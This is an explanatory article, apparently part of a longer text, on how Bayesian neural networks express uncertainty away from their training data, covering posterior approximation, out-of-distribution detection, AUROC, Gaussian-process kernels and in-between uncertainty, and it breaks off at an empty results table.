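# Bayesian neural networks away from their training data: uncertainty, sparse data and output constraints

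## What is a Bayesian neural network, and what is its uncertainty meant to show?

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights have a probability distribution instead of single values. While an ordinary trained network gives one output for each input, a BNN represents many networks that fit the training data more or less well, and the spread of their outputs is used as a measure of uncertainty. David MacKay and Radford Neal developed the approach in the first half of the 1990s, according to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026). Much of the current interest comes from uses such as driving and medical diagnosis, where a confident wrong answer can do harm.

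People who use BNNs usually hope that the spread is small near the training data and grows farther from it, so that a large spread can serve as a warning. The definition of a BNN does not guarantee this behavior.

### From one set of weights to a distribution

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it. The input $x$ is a list of numbers, for instance the pixels of a picture. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of weights $W$, adds another list of numbers $b$ (the biases), and applies a simple non-linear function $A$ to the result. In the notation of Chang (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, layer $i$ computes

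$$h_i = A_i(W_i h_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad h_0 = x,$$

and the last layer's result is the output. A common choice for $A$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Write $w$ for all the weights and biases together. Fixing $w$ fixes an output for every possible input, including inputs for which the task makes no sense. Miani's doctoral thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), has the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that returns an answer for a picture of a pizza.

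Ordinary training searches for one good $w$ by lowering a loss, which adds up the errors on the training data and usually a penalty on large weights (weight decay). Miani explains that this loss is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of a Bayesian posterior density, where the errors correspond to the likelihood and the penalty corresponds to the prior. Ordinary training therefore searches for the peak of a posterior, without using the rest of the distribution.

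The Bayesian treatment keeps the rest. It starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weights that holds before any data come in. The usual choice is a Gaussian centred on zero, with the same variance for every weight. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability of the outputs in the training data $D$ if $w$ were the right weights. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}.$$

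The denominator is the likelihood averaged over all the weights that the prior allows. This integral has as many dimensions as the network has weights, and it is infeasible to compute for all but the simplest networks. We therefore know the posterior only up to a constant factor, which is enough to tell how many times more probable one set of weights is than another.

To predict the output $y^*$ at a new input $x^*$, a BNN averages over the posterior:

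$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y^* \mid x^*, w^{(s)}).$$

This is the posterior predictive. The sum on the right is its practical version, as given in *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026), which averages the predictions of $S$ networks sampled from the posterior, all given the same input.

A prior over weights is hard to judge directly because we have no beliefs about what value an individual weight should take. But each setting of the weights $w$ defines a function, so the weight prior and the architecture together induce a prior over functions. This function-space prior matters most where there are no data to update it.

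### A small example

The network $f(x) = b + v \cdot \max(0, x)$ has a single hidden ReLU unit and two numbers to learn, $b$ and $v$. Its only training example is a slightly noisy output of 2 at $x = 1$. Three draws from the posterior might be as follows.

| | $b$ | $v$ | Output at $x = 1$ | Output at $x = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | 0 | 2 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Sample B | 1.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
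| Sample C | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Mean | | | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.08 | 4.12 |

The training example pins down the sum $b + v$ at about 2 and leaves open how the sum divides between the two numbers. At $x = 1$ only the sum matters, so the samples agree. At $x = 6$ the output is $b + 6v$, the division matters a great deal, and the standard deviation is some fifty times larger. (Three samples are far too few for a real estimate.)

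The large spread at $x = 6$ comes as much from the model as from the missing data. If the designer had fixed $b$ at zero, the same training example would force $v$ close to 2. Draws of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 would then give predictions of 11.4, 12.0 and 12.6 at $x = 6$, with a standard deviation of only 0.49, so most of the uncertainty would disappear even though the data and the input are unchanged.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

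Disagreement among posterior samples measures epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about which function is right. More data can reduce it. For instance, a second training example at $x = 6$ would rule out at least two of the three samples above. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in the output that would remain even if we knew the right function, such as the noise of a measuring instrument.

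For regression the law of total variance separates the two. Let each sampled network give a mean $\mu_s(x)$ and a noise variance $\sigma_s^2(x)$, and let $\bar\mu(x)$ be the average of the means. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} \sigma_s^2(x) \;+\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} \bigl(\mu_s(x) - \bar\mu(x)\bigr)^2 .$$

The first term is the aleatoric variance and the second is the epistemic variance. If the noise variance in the example is 0.04 everywhere, the total at $x = 1$ is 0.04 + 0.007, mostly from noise. At $x = 6$ it is 0.04 + 17.0, nearly all from differences between the networks' means. If all three networks gave a mean of 7 and a noise variance of 17 at some other input, the total variance would be about the same as at $x = 6$, but all of it would come from noise.

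Classifiers have the same problem with entropy, their usual measure of total uncertainty. With two classes, entropy is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even split. Suppose three posterior samples each give a blurred picture of a cat or a dog a cat probability of 0.5, but give another picture 0.98, 0.5 and 0.02. Both sets average to 0.5, so the posterior predictive has an entropy of 1 bit for each picture, although the samples agree on the blurred but familiar one and disagree on the other. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual samples from this total leaves the mutual information between output and weights, a standard epistemic measure for classifiers. It is 0 bits for the blurred picture and about 0.57 bits for the other.

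This is why D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, measure uncertainty by disagreement when they ask whether an input is unfamiliar. Entropy can also mislead in the opposite direction, by being low on an input that is nothing like the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a classifier for cats and dogs may label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane has the features that separate the two animals.

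The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than it looks in the formula. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as aleatoric under one choice of model and input features and as epistemic under another. Researchers also still disagree about what epistemic uncertainty should mean.

### How to approximate the posterior

Nobody can compute the posterior of a realistic network exactly, so practitioners approximate it. The crudest approximation is the MAP solution, the single set of weights with the highest posterior density, which is close to what ordinary training with weight decay finds. It gives only one function, so it can't show uncertainty through disagreement between functions. The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian around the MAP solution, wide in directions where the loss is flat and narrow where it curves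 sharply. Practitioners can add it after training, and often apply it only to the last layer.

Variational inference takes a distribution from a simple family and adjusts its parameters to bring it as close as possible to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the common mean-field version, every weight has its own independent Gaussian, which doubles the number of parameters to learn.

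Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape where lower ground means higher posterior density. It gives the ball random pushes and records its positions as samples. These samples approach the true posterior if HMC runs long enough, so researchers use it as a reference for methods that need less computation. Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) moves a set of networks, called particles, at the same time. Each particle moves towards higher posterior density while a repulsive force keeps it away from its neighbours. This force stops the particles from simply settling at nearby density peaks and spreads them out until they resemble a set of posterior samples.

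A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, often five, that are trained separately from different random starting weights. It approximates the posterior only in special cases, but Gillis and Trappenberg describe it as the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning.

That ranking partly reflects how much computation each method needs, which has changed. Sommer and Rügamer argue that once a sampler has a good starting point, drawing the samples now takes about as long as the initial training, whereas older methods and software took 10 or 100 times as long. On a small regression task about airfoils, a deep ensemble needed 35 members to match a single sampling run of 1,000 draws, and it took longer. The network there had only three hidden layers of 16 units each, so this result alone is weak evidence about larger networks. But they also collect cases with 11 million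 to 218 million weights in which sampling matched or beat ensembles or ordinary training on most measures.

### What counts as an unfamiliar input?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that is improbable under the distribution that produced the training inputs, or that lies outside that distribution's support, the region where it can produce inputs. D'Angelo and Henning use this definition but say they do not offer it as a general one.

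Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while the relationship between input and output stays the same. For example, a digit classifier trained on handwriting might be given printed digits. A printed seven is still a seven, so a correct label exists. Li and colleagues contrast this with semantic shift, in which inputs come from classes absent from training. If a cat-and-dog classifier is given an image of an airplane, none of its labels is correct.

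A universal definition fails for mathematical reasons as well as practical ones. Calling an input OOD when its probability density falls below some threshold doesn't work well in many dimensions. A standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all draws from it lie about 32 units away. A density threshold would therefore accept the centre as normal, even though draws almost never land near it. The typical set, a concept from information theory, deals with this problem, but D'Angelo and Henning note that a criterion built on it would have to apply to sets of inputs, while a deployed network has to process one input at a time. They also raise a difficulty with using the distribution's support, the region where its density is above zero. Photographs occupy a thin region in the space of all possible pixel values, so a trace of noise is enough to push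 a picture out of it, and few people would want such a picture flagged as OOD.

In practice, definitions of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs differ because users want different things. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) leaves the choice of distribution to the application. It says most researchers use OOD to mean new classes, while some include covariate shift, and it also defines OOD inputs as those to which the model cannot, or is not meant to, generalise. For safety engineers, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines OOD relative to a system's declared bounds of operation. If a vehicle's makers declared only daylight driving, a night scene would be OOD under that definition even if the training data included some night scenes.

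### Detecting, predicting well and staying plausible

Three requirements for a network's behaviour away from its training data are easy to confuse. Suppose a network has learned to predict body weight from height using adults between 150 and 200 cm tall, and it is then given the height of a toddler, 80 cm. It could be required to flag the input as unfamiliar, to predict well, which here means about 11 kg, or at least to give a plausible output, which requires a weight above zero.

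A BNN can detect an unfamiliar input, predict accurately or give only plausible outputs without doing the other two. If adults gain 0.9 kg per centimetre around a value of 70 kg at 175 cm, a straight line through their data gives −15.5 kg for the toddler. A BNN might attach a huge standard deviation to that figure. It would then have detected the unfamiliar input but still predicted an impossible weight. If three posterior samples all give 45 kg, the prediction is plausible but wrong, and the lack of spread gives no warning. Samples of −40, 11 and 62 kg have a large spread and average to the correct 11 kg, but one of the three functions is impossible. Someone who checks only the mean would miss the impossible function. Such cases matter for output constraints, which are rules about required or forbidden outputs that a designer can write into the prior.

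The literature mostly addresses the first two demands, and addresses them separately. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes the standard detection task, in which a perfect monitor rejects every input from outside the training distribution and accepts every other input. The task ignores whether the monitored network's predictions are correct, so a monitor is scored as correct even when it rejects an out-of-distribution input that the network would have got right, or accepts a familiar input that the network gets wrong.

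Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means predicting well on shifted inputs. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that no model can generalise to a test distribution that bears no resemblance to the training distribution. Where data are missing, the connection between the two has to come from prior knowledge. But prior knowledge that helps a model predict well on OOD inputs can also make its uncertainty less useful for detecting them. D'Angelo and Henning give the example of a function known to be periodic. A prior that favours periodic functions continues the pattern beyond the data with little uncertainty. This helps prediction if the pattern does continue, but it makes the uncertainty useless for telling whether an input lies outside the training range.

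### AUROC, the usual score for detection

OOD detection is a yes-or-no classification problem, and researchers usually score it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For example, a BNN might assign standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 to three familiar inputs and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 to three OOD inputs. The detector flags every input whose standard deviation is above a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.4 flags two of the OOD inputs and one familiar input, while a threshold of 0.25 flags all three OOD inputs and the same familiar one. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of familiar inputs flagged for every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it.

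An easier way to calculate the AUROC is to pair each OOD input with each familiar one and find the fraction of pairs in which the OOD input has the higher uncertainty. Here, that is true of every pair except 0.3 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Li and colleagues report a score only slightly above chance, 0.537, for a detector based on distances between a network's internal features, when an image classifier for airplanes, cats and trucks was given pictures of dogs.

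AUROC depends only on the order of the standard deviations, so multiplying them all by ten leaves it at 0.89. It doesn't show where to set the threshold or whether a stated standard deviation is the right size. It also depends on which OOD inputs the tester picked. D'Angelo and Henning computed exact posteriors for infinitely wide one-layer ReLU networks that distinguished between two handwritten digits. The average AUROC was 0.995 when the OOD inputs were pictures of clothing and 0.884 when they were the other eight digits.

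A high AUROC doesn't show that a model's predictions are good either. In one of the results that Sommer and Rügamer collect, sampling 218 million of the language model Llama 3's 8 billion weights raised the AUROC from 0.80 with ordinary training to 0.95, but the loss on English text got slightly worse, from 4.20 to 4.40.

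## Does the exact posterior become uncertain away from the data?

Whether a Bayesian neural network is uncertain about unfamiliar inputs depends on its prior. Bayes' rule alone does not guarantee that posterior samples will disagree on those inputs, and under some common priors they agree.

Many researchers have assumed that the exact posterior becomes uncertain away from the data. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) describes the usual theoretical view that abnormally high epistemic uncertainty reveals an OOD input and that only BNNs can supply this uncertainty. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe questioned this view in a short workshop paper, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021), and D'Angelo and Henning then developed the argument at length. They studied the true posterior as far as they could, so that a poor approximation could not explain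 the results.

Their thought experiment has a model class with only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which give different outputs at every input. The data come from $g$ and cover a limited range of inputs. For instance, let $g(x) = x$ and $h(x) = x + 1$, with noise of standard deviation 0.5. Ten training examples with inputs between 0 and 1 would typically favour $g$ by more than a million to one. Almost every posterior sample is then $g$, so the samples agree at $x = 0.5$ and also at $x = 1{,}000$, where there are no data.

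A neural network can represent far more than two functions, but those that fit the training examples need not disagree away from the data. In the small network from the previous section, $f(x) = b + v \cdot \max(0, x)$, this depends on where the examples are. If they all have negative inputs, they determine $b$ but do not constrain $v$, so the spread at $x = 6$ stays large however many examples there are. Plenty of examples at $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ determine both numbers, and the spread at $x = 6$ then disappears without any data there.

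Miani's thesis gives a general version of this for a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. The approximate posterior is the same as the prior in the directions of weight space that the data leave free. Predictions for an unfamiliar input have a large spread only if the output there depends on those free directions, and whether it does depends on the architecture as well as the distance from the data.

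### Why very wide networks become Gaussian processes

D'Angelo and Henning wanted to study real architectures without approximating the posterior, so they used networks with infinitely wide layers. Under a suitable prior, these networks become Gaussian processes, whose posterior we can compute exactly.

A Gaussian process (GP) is a distribution over functions in which the outputs at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. If its mean is zero, its kernel $k(x, x')$ describes it completely. The kernel is the covariance between the outputs at two inputs, so it determines how much we can learn about one output from an observation of the other.

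Radford Neal found the connection for networks with one hidden layer. The output of such a network is a bias plus a sum over its $H$ hidden units,

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j h_j(x),$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the activation of unit $j$. Under the prior, the terms of the sum are independent and have the same distribution. If each $v_j$ has variance $\sigma_w^2 / H$, the variance of the sum stays finite as $H$ grows, and the central limit theorem makes the sum Gaussian. The same reasoning applies to the outputs at several inputs together. The resulting kernel is

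$$k(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[h(x)\, h(x')\bigr],$$

with the average taken over the prior on the weights that feed the hidden unit. Later work extended the result to deep networks, where one applies the same step layer by layer. The activation function, the depth and the weight variances therefore fix the kernel before any data arrive.

Given training inputs $X$ and a noise variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior variance of the function at a new input $x_*$ is

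$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - k(x_*, X)\,\bigl[K(X,X) + \sigma^2 I\bigr]^{-1} k(X, x_*).$$

Here $K(X,X)$ is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs. The first term is the prior variance at $x_*$, and the second is how much the data reduce it. The training outputs do not appear in the formula, so with a fixed kernel and noise level, two data sets with the same inputs but different outputs give the same uncertainty.

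### How the kernel decides where the uncertainty is high

With a single training input $x_1$ the formula becomes

$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \frac{k(x_*, x_1)^2}{k(x_1, x_1) + \sigma^2}.$$

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $\exp(-d^2 / 2\ell^2)$, falls towards zero within a few length-scales $\ell$ as the distance $d$ between two inputs grows. A periodic kernel such as $\exp(-2\sin^2(\pi d / p))$ returns to 1 whenever $d$ is a multiple of the period $p$. The table uses a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01, a length-scale of 1 and a period of 3.

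| Distance from the training input | Variance, RBF kernel | Variance, periodic kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Three length-scales away from the data, the exact posterior under the RBF kernel has returned to almost the full prior variance. The exact posterior under the periodic kernel still has a variance of about 0.01 there, and it is no higher ten periods away, because the kernel treats inputs a whole period apart as the same input.

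When there are many training examples, the RBF kernel gives a posterior variance that rises where training inputs are sparse. The term subtracted from the prior variance resembles a kernel density estimate, which estimates how common inputs are by placing a small bump on each training input and adding up the bumps. D'Angelo and Henning loosely describe the resulting epistemic uncertainty as a constant minus the density of the inputs. This analogy requires the prior variance to be the same everywhere and the kernel to decrease with distance.

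The kernel of a ReLU network meets neither condition. For one hidden layer, a one-dimensional input, and weight and bias variances of 1, the prior variance is $1 + (1 + x^2)/2$, which is 1.5 at $x = 0$ and 51.5 at $x = 10$. The covariance between two inputs depends on their size and on the angle between them. Suppose there are training examples at −2 and 2, again with a noise variance of 0.01. The inputs 0 and 4 are both two units from the nearest example. The RBF kernel gives them similar variances, 0.96 and 0.98. The ReLU kernel gives 0.35 at 0, in the gap between the examples, and 0.70 at 4. With the ReLU kernel, a detector that rejects inputs with variances above 0.5 would therefore reject only the input at 4.

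That may be a reasonable belief about the function, since wide ReLU networks favour functions that don't bend much between nearby points, but it doesn't reliably indicate where the data were.

### Two clusters of points

D'Angelo and Henning tested several kernels on 20 training points drawn from two Gaussian clusters centred on (−2, −2) and (2, 2). They treated the task as regression with Gaussian noise of variance 0.02, which keeps the GP posterior exact. With the RBF kernel, the uncertainty was low around the two clusters and high elsewhere. With the kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network, the uncertainty did not follow the clusters, although the mean prediction fitted the task well.

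Changing the activation function could fix the problem, so infinite width was not the cause. Networks with a cosine activation gave almost the same plot as the RBF kernel. RBF networks, whose hidden units respond to the distance between the input and a centre, did too, except that their uncertainty fell towards the edges of the plot. Their kernel contains a factor that shrinks as the input gets larger, which reduces the prior variance.

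For finite-width networks, D'Angelo and Henning ran five HMC chains of 5,000 steps each and kept 1,000 samples in total. At moderate widths, the uncertainty already resembled that of the corresponding infinite network. They also used HMC to treat the clusters as a classification problem, and found the same contrast between ReLU and the other two. But the density analogy is unproven for classification, because the posterior has no closed form.

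A harder data set had 50 points on two concentric rings. The centre and the space between the rings were empty but surrounded by data. Only the RBF kernel and the RBF network were uncertain enough there to make outliers detectable.

The prior distribution of the weights matters as much as the activation. For one small regression task, D'Angelo and Henning ran HMC twice on the same network, first with a weight variance of $\sigma_w^2 / H$, where $H$ is the layer's width, and then with $\sigma_w^2$. Both posteriors fitted the data well, but their uncertainties outside the data were very different. This is unsurprising, because in a layer of 100 units, leaving out the division by $H$ multiplies the prior variance of the weighted sum by 100. In practice, a designer cannot tell from a good fit which of the two priors to trust away from the data.

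### Handwritten digits and photographs

The case for the RBF kernel is weaker for images. D'Angelo and Henning again treated classification as regression to keep the posteriors exact, this time on their SplitMNIST tasks, the pairs of handwritten digits from the previous section. The table compares the ReLU network's scores with those of three other kernels, averaged over the tasks.

| Kernel | Test accuracy (%) | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
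|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, length-scale 1 | 99.35 | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, length-scale 5 | 99.45 | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.86 | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| Cosine, weight variance 100 | 98.99 | 0.895 | 0.973 |

The ReLU kernel, which did badly in the plane, is better than these RBF kernels at detecting clothing and about as good at detecting other digits. This is probably because the RBF kernel measures distance pixel by pixel, and some OOD images are closer to a training image by this measure than some test digits are. A short length-scale then makes the model too uncertain about some test digits, a long one makes it too confident about some OOD images, and no length-scale in between avoids both errors.

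D'Angelo and Henning also deliberately picked out extreme cases, the OOD image with the lowest uncertainty and the familiar test digit with the highest. These show how the ordering can go wrong, but the AUROC is a better guide to how often it does. With the ReLU kernel, reversals are rare for clothing (0.995) and more common for other digits (0.884). More worryingly, the ReLU kernel's uncertainty was not always lowest at the training images. When they searched flat slices through the space of images for the points of lowest uncertainty, the images they found hardly looked like digits.

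Wide networks did better in *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which used CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and a classification likelihood instead of regression. Adlam and colleagues sampled the posterior of an infinitely wide convolutional network and compared it with an ordinary trained network of the same design. The infinite network was more accurate (60.9% against 57.6%), and its average gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller (0.031 against 0.283). On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, its mean confidence was 0.463, against 0.718 for the trained network. Adlam and colleagues conclude that ordinary training, rather than the prior, is partly responsible for the overconfidence of neural networks.

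These numbers are better evidence that the exact posterior is well calibrated than that it detects unfamiliar images. The infinite network was less confident than the trained network on familiar photographs as well as on the house numbers, and its extra drop in confidence on the house numbers was modest at best. Its small calibration gap implies a mean confidence of between 0.58 and 0.64 on familiar photographs, so its confidence fell by 0.12 to 0.18 on the house numbers. The trained network's mean confidence on familiar photographs cannot have been more than about 0.86, so its confidence fell by at most 0.14. Confidence also mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so it differs from the disagreement that D'Angelo and Henning measured.

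### Does better generalisation make detection worse?

The periodic prior from the previous section helps prediction but spoils OOD detection, an example of what D'Angelo and Henning see as a wider trade-off. Knowledge about the task improves prediction by ruling out functions, but uncertainty is high on OOD inputs only if many of the remaining functions disagree there.

To measure the gain in prediction, they compared an RBF kernel with a periodic one on 35 noisy observations of a sine wave between 0 and 12.5, about two periods.

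| Measure | RBF kernel | Periodic kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss (scale 0 to 1) | 0.117 | 0.102 |
| Divergence of posterior from prior | 8.34 | 7.23 |
| Bound on expected loss | 0.563 | 0.519 |
| Log marginal likelihood | −31.5 | −27.1 |

The bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory and combines the training loss with the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. The expected loss on new data from the same distribution is below the bound with probability at least 99% over the draw of the training data. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the training outputs under the prior. The difference of 4.4 in its logarithm means that these outputs were about 80 times more probable under the periodic prior.

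The periodic kernel is better on every row of the table, but all four measures concern the range where there are data. The loss of detection shows up only in the plots, so the table supports just half of the claim. The bounds are also too loose to guarantee much. They apply to single functions drawn from the posterior, and the averaged prediction may have up to twice the loss. The loss cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 0.5 guarantees nothing about the averaged prediction.

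The digit results do not show a consistent trade-off. Switching from the ReLU kernel to the RBF kernel with length-scale 5 raises accuracy, slightly improves detection of other digits and slightly worsens detection of clothing. The differences in accuracy and in the digits' AUROC are smaller than the variation between tasks. D'Angelo and Henning claim only that the two aims can conflict, which their sine-wave example proves. The conflict arises when prior knowledge is applied to all inputs, including those for which nobody has checked it.

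The periodic kernel's small uncertainty can be defended. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) argues that a kernel with a higher marginal likelihood gives a better estimate of epistemic uncertainty, because the functions in its posterior fit the training data better and so represent the plausible functions more faithfully. If the wave continues, the periodic kernel's small uncertainty is justified. But marginal likelihood evaluates a kernel only on the training data. Two kernels that coincide between 0 and 12.5 and differ beyond would have the same marginal likelihood but could give very different uncertainties at $x = 20$, so choosing between them requires other knowledge of whether the wave continues.

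Li and colleagues make a more general objection to using epistemic uncertainty to detect OOD inputs. They argue that with unlimited in-distribution data, the posterior shrinks to a point and epistemic uncertainty vanishes, even though OOD inputs still exist. They illustrated this with a Bayesian last layer on fixed image features, trained to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the posterior contracted and detection got worse, approaching the performance of the MAP solution.

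This argument assumes that enough familiar data would determine every weight that matters, as with a linear layer on fixed features. The assumption fails for the small ReLU network with only negative training inputs, because no amount of data at negative inputs determines $v$. D'Angelo and Henning likewise note that uncertainty outside the support of the data may remain even with infinite data, and they doubt that "epistemic" still fits uncertainty that data from the task can never reduce.

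### Can a different activation function repair the prior?

If the kernel causes the problem, designers could choose an architecture with a better one. Much of the work on such architectures aims for a stationary prior, which looks the same after any shift of the inputs and so has constant variance. *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning* (2020) introduced activation functions that imitate the Matérn kernels, a family widely used in GP models, and made the prior stationary in a limited region. *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (2021) extended stationarity to the whole input space. Outside the training data, the predictions of these networks return to the prior and become more uncertain. The networks performed about as well as standard ones on familiar data and were not overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

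Periodic activations have the opposite effect from the one in the sine-wave example. Each hidden unit repeats at its own random frequency, so the sum of many units does not repeat.

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) is about agents that must recognize unfamiliar situations in order to seek them out. On a one-dimensional regression task, models with a ReLU network as their prior became confident between clusters of training data, even though their predictions there were inaccurate. Models with a prior built from random features with an RBF length-scale stayed uncertain in these gaps. These models only approximate a posterior, but the result matches the exact calculations.

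Another approach is to train a network's prior to resemble a chosen GP, but this works only over the range of inputs used for the matching. The network may be either too confident or too uncertain far outside that range, according to *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes* (2024). D'Angelo and Henning raise the same problem with priors defined in function space, since the designer must specify in advance where the OOD inputs are in order to cover them.

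*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) proposes replacing priors over weights with a prior on the data. It argues that weight priors cannot distinguish regions full of training data from empty ones. This is literally true of any prior chosen before the data arrive, including the RBF kernel. But only the posterior needs to make this distinction, and the cosine networks show that it can do so with an ordinary Gaussian prior over weights, at least in two dimensions.

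### Networks that learn their features

In the infinite-width limit, the kernel is fixed in advance. The argument may not apply to networks used in practice, because they adapt their internal features to the task, which is a large part of why they work.

Some theoretical work lets the width and the number of training examples grow together. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) summarises the result as kernels that change in scale after training. *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (2025) finds that the hidden units of fully connected Bayesian networks learn features in this limit, but that the posterior over functions is still a GP with a rescaled kernel. If so, D'Angelo and Henning's concern still applies, because multiplying a ReLU kernel by a constant doesn't make it depend on distance.

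Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, reach a different conclusion by strengthening the likelihood in proportion to the width $n$. Under the prior, a wide network's internal kernel $\kappa$ is almost always close to the infinite-width kernel, and the probability of a departure shrinks like $e^{-n I(\kappa)}$, where $I$ measures how rare that kernel is. With the stronger likelihood, a better fit can pay for a rare kernel. The posterior concentrates on the kernel that minimises

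$$I(\kappa) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, y^\top (\kappa_{DD} + I_d)^{-1} y,$$

where $y$ holds the training outputs, $\kappa_{DD}$ is the kernel between training inputs and $I_d$ is the identity matrix. Unless all the outputs are zero, this is never the infinite-width kernel. The training outputs, which had no influence on the variance of a GP with a fixed kernel, now help to choose the kernel itself.

In their experiments, ReLU networks with one hidden layer learned a step function from six inputs between −3 and 2. The predictions moved away from those of the fixed kernel as the test input left the training range. At $x = 5$, samples from the concentrated posterior of a network with 128 hidden units had a mean of 1.94 and a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 1.88 and 1.98 under the usual likelihood. The step function equals 1 there, so both means are nearly 1 too high. The usual posterior is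 wide enough to cover the error, but the concentrated posterior's mean is about five standard deviations from the true value. This example shows that a posterior can adapt its kernel to the data and still be confidently wrong outside the training range, but not that learned features reduce uncertainty, because the two spreads come from different strengths of likelihood.

None of this establishes how the exact posterior of a large image or language model behaves. D'Angelo and Henning warn that their arguments rest on low-dimensional problems and that we should not expect the RBF kernel's good behaviour to carry over to images. They also assume that the model class contains the right function. Their claim that Bayesian inference has no built-in link to OOD detection needs less support, since one counterexample is enough to establish it.

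If we don't know how well the true posterior would detect OOD inputs, we can't use a high OOD detection score on the same inputs to judge whether an approximation is close to that posterior. Papers that introduce a new approximate method still often report this score as evidence of quality.

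## What do approximate posteriors lose between and beyond the data?

The exact posterior of a ReLU network with one hidden layer is more uncertain in a gap between two groups of training points than at the points themselves. Two widely used approximations, mean-field variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout, can lose almost all of this in-between uncertainty. Far outside the data, an ordinary ReLU classifier becomes arbitrarily confident. A Gaussian approximation to the posterior limits this confidence but does not necessarily make it low.

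### Why a gap needs weights that vary together

For the spread to be large in a gap, the sampled functions must disagree there and still agree at the data on both sides. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, explain what this requires of the weights with a network of two hidden ReLU units. A simplified version is

$$f(x) = b + v_1 \max(0, x - k_1) + v_2 \max(0, x - k_2),$$

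where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the kinks, the inputs at which the two units switch on. Suppose there are many training examples at $x = 0$ with output 0 and many at $x = 4$ with output 4. Fix $b = 0$, $k_1 = 2$ and $v_1 = 1$. The first unit then contributes 2 at $x = 4$, and the second must contribute the other 2, so $v_2(4 - k_2)$ has to equal 2.

| $k_2$ | $v_2$ | Output at 0 | Output at 3 | Output at 4 |
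|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 7.0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The first three networks fit the data and disagree at $x = 3$, as posterior samples should. The last two combine the kink of one good network with the output weight of another, and they miss the data at $x = 4$. A mean-field approximation treats $k_2$ and $v_2$ as independent, so it can't include the first three networks without including the last two. It must either fit the data badly or shrink the variances, which removes the spread of predictions in the gap. In practice, mean-field training switches off surplus hidden units so that it can fit the data with as few fixed weights as possible.

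To see how much this hurts predictions on real data, Foong and colleagues made a gap in each of nine standard regression data sets. They sorted the examples by one input variable, kept the middle third for testing and trained on the rest, then repeated this for every input variable. The table gives the average log-likelihood of the test outputs (higher is better) for networks with one hidden layer and tanh activations, on the two data sets with the worst failures.

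| Method | Naval, random split | Naval, gap | Energy, random split | Energy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
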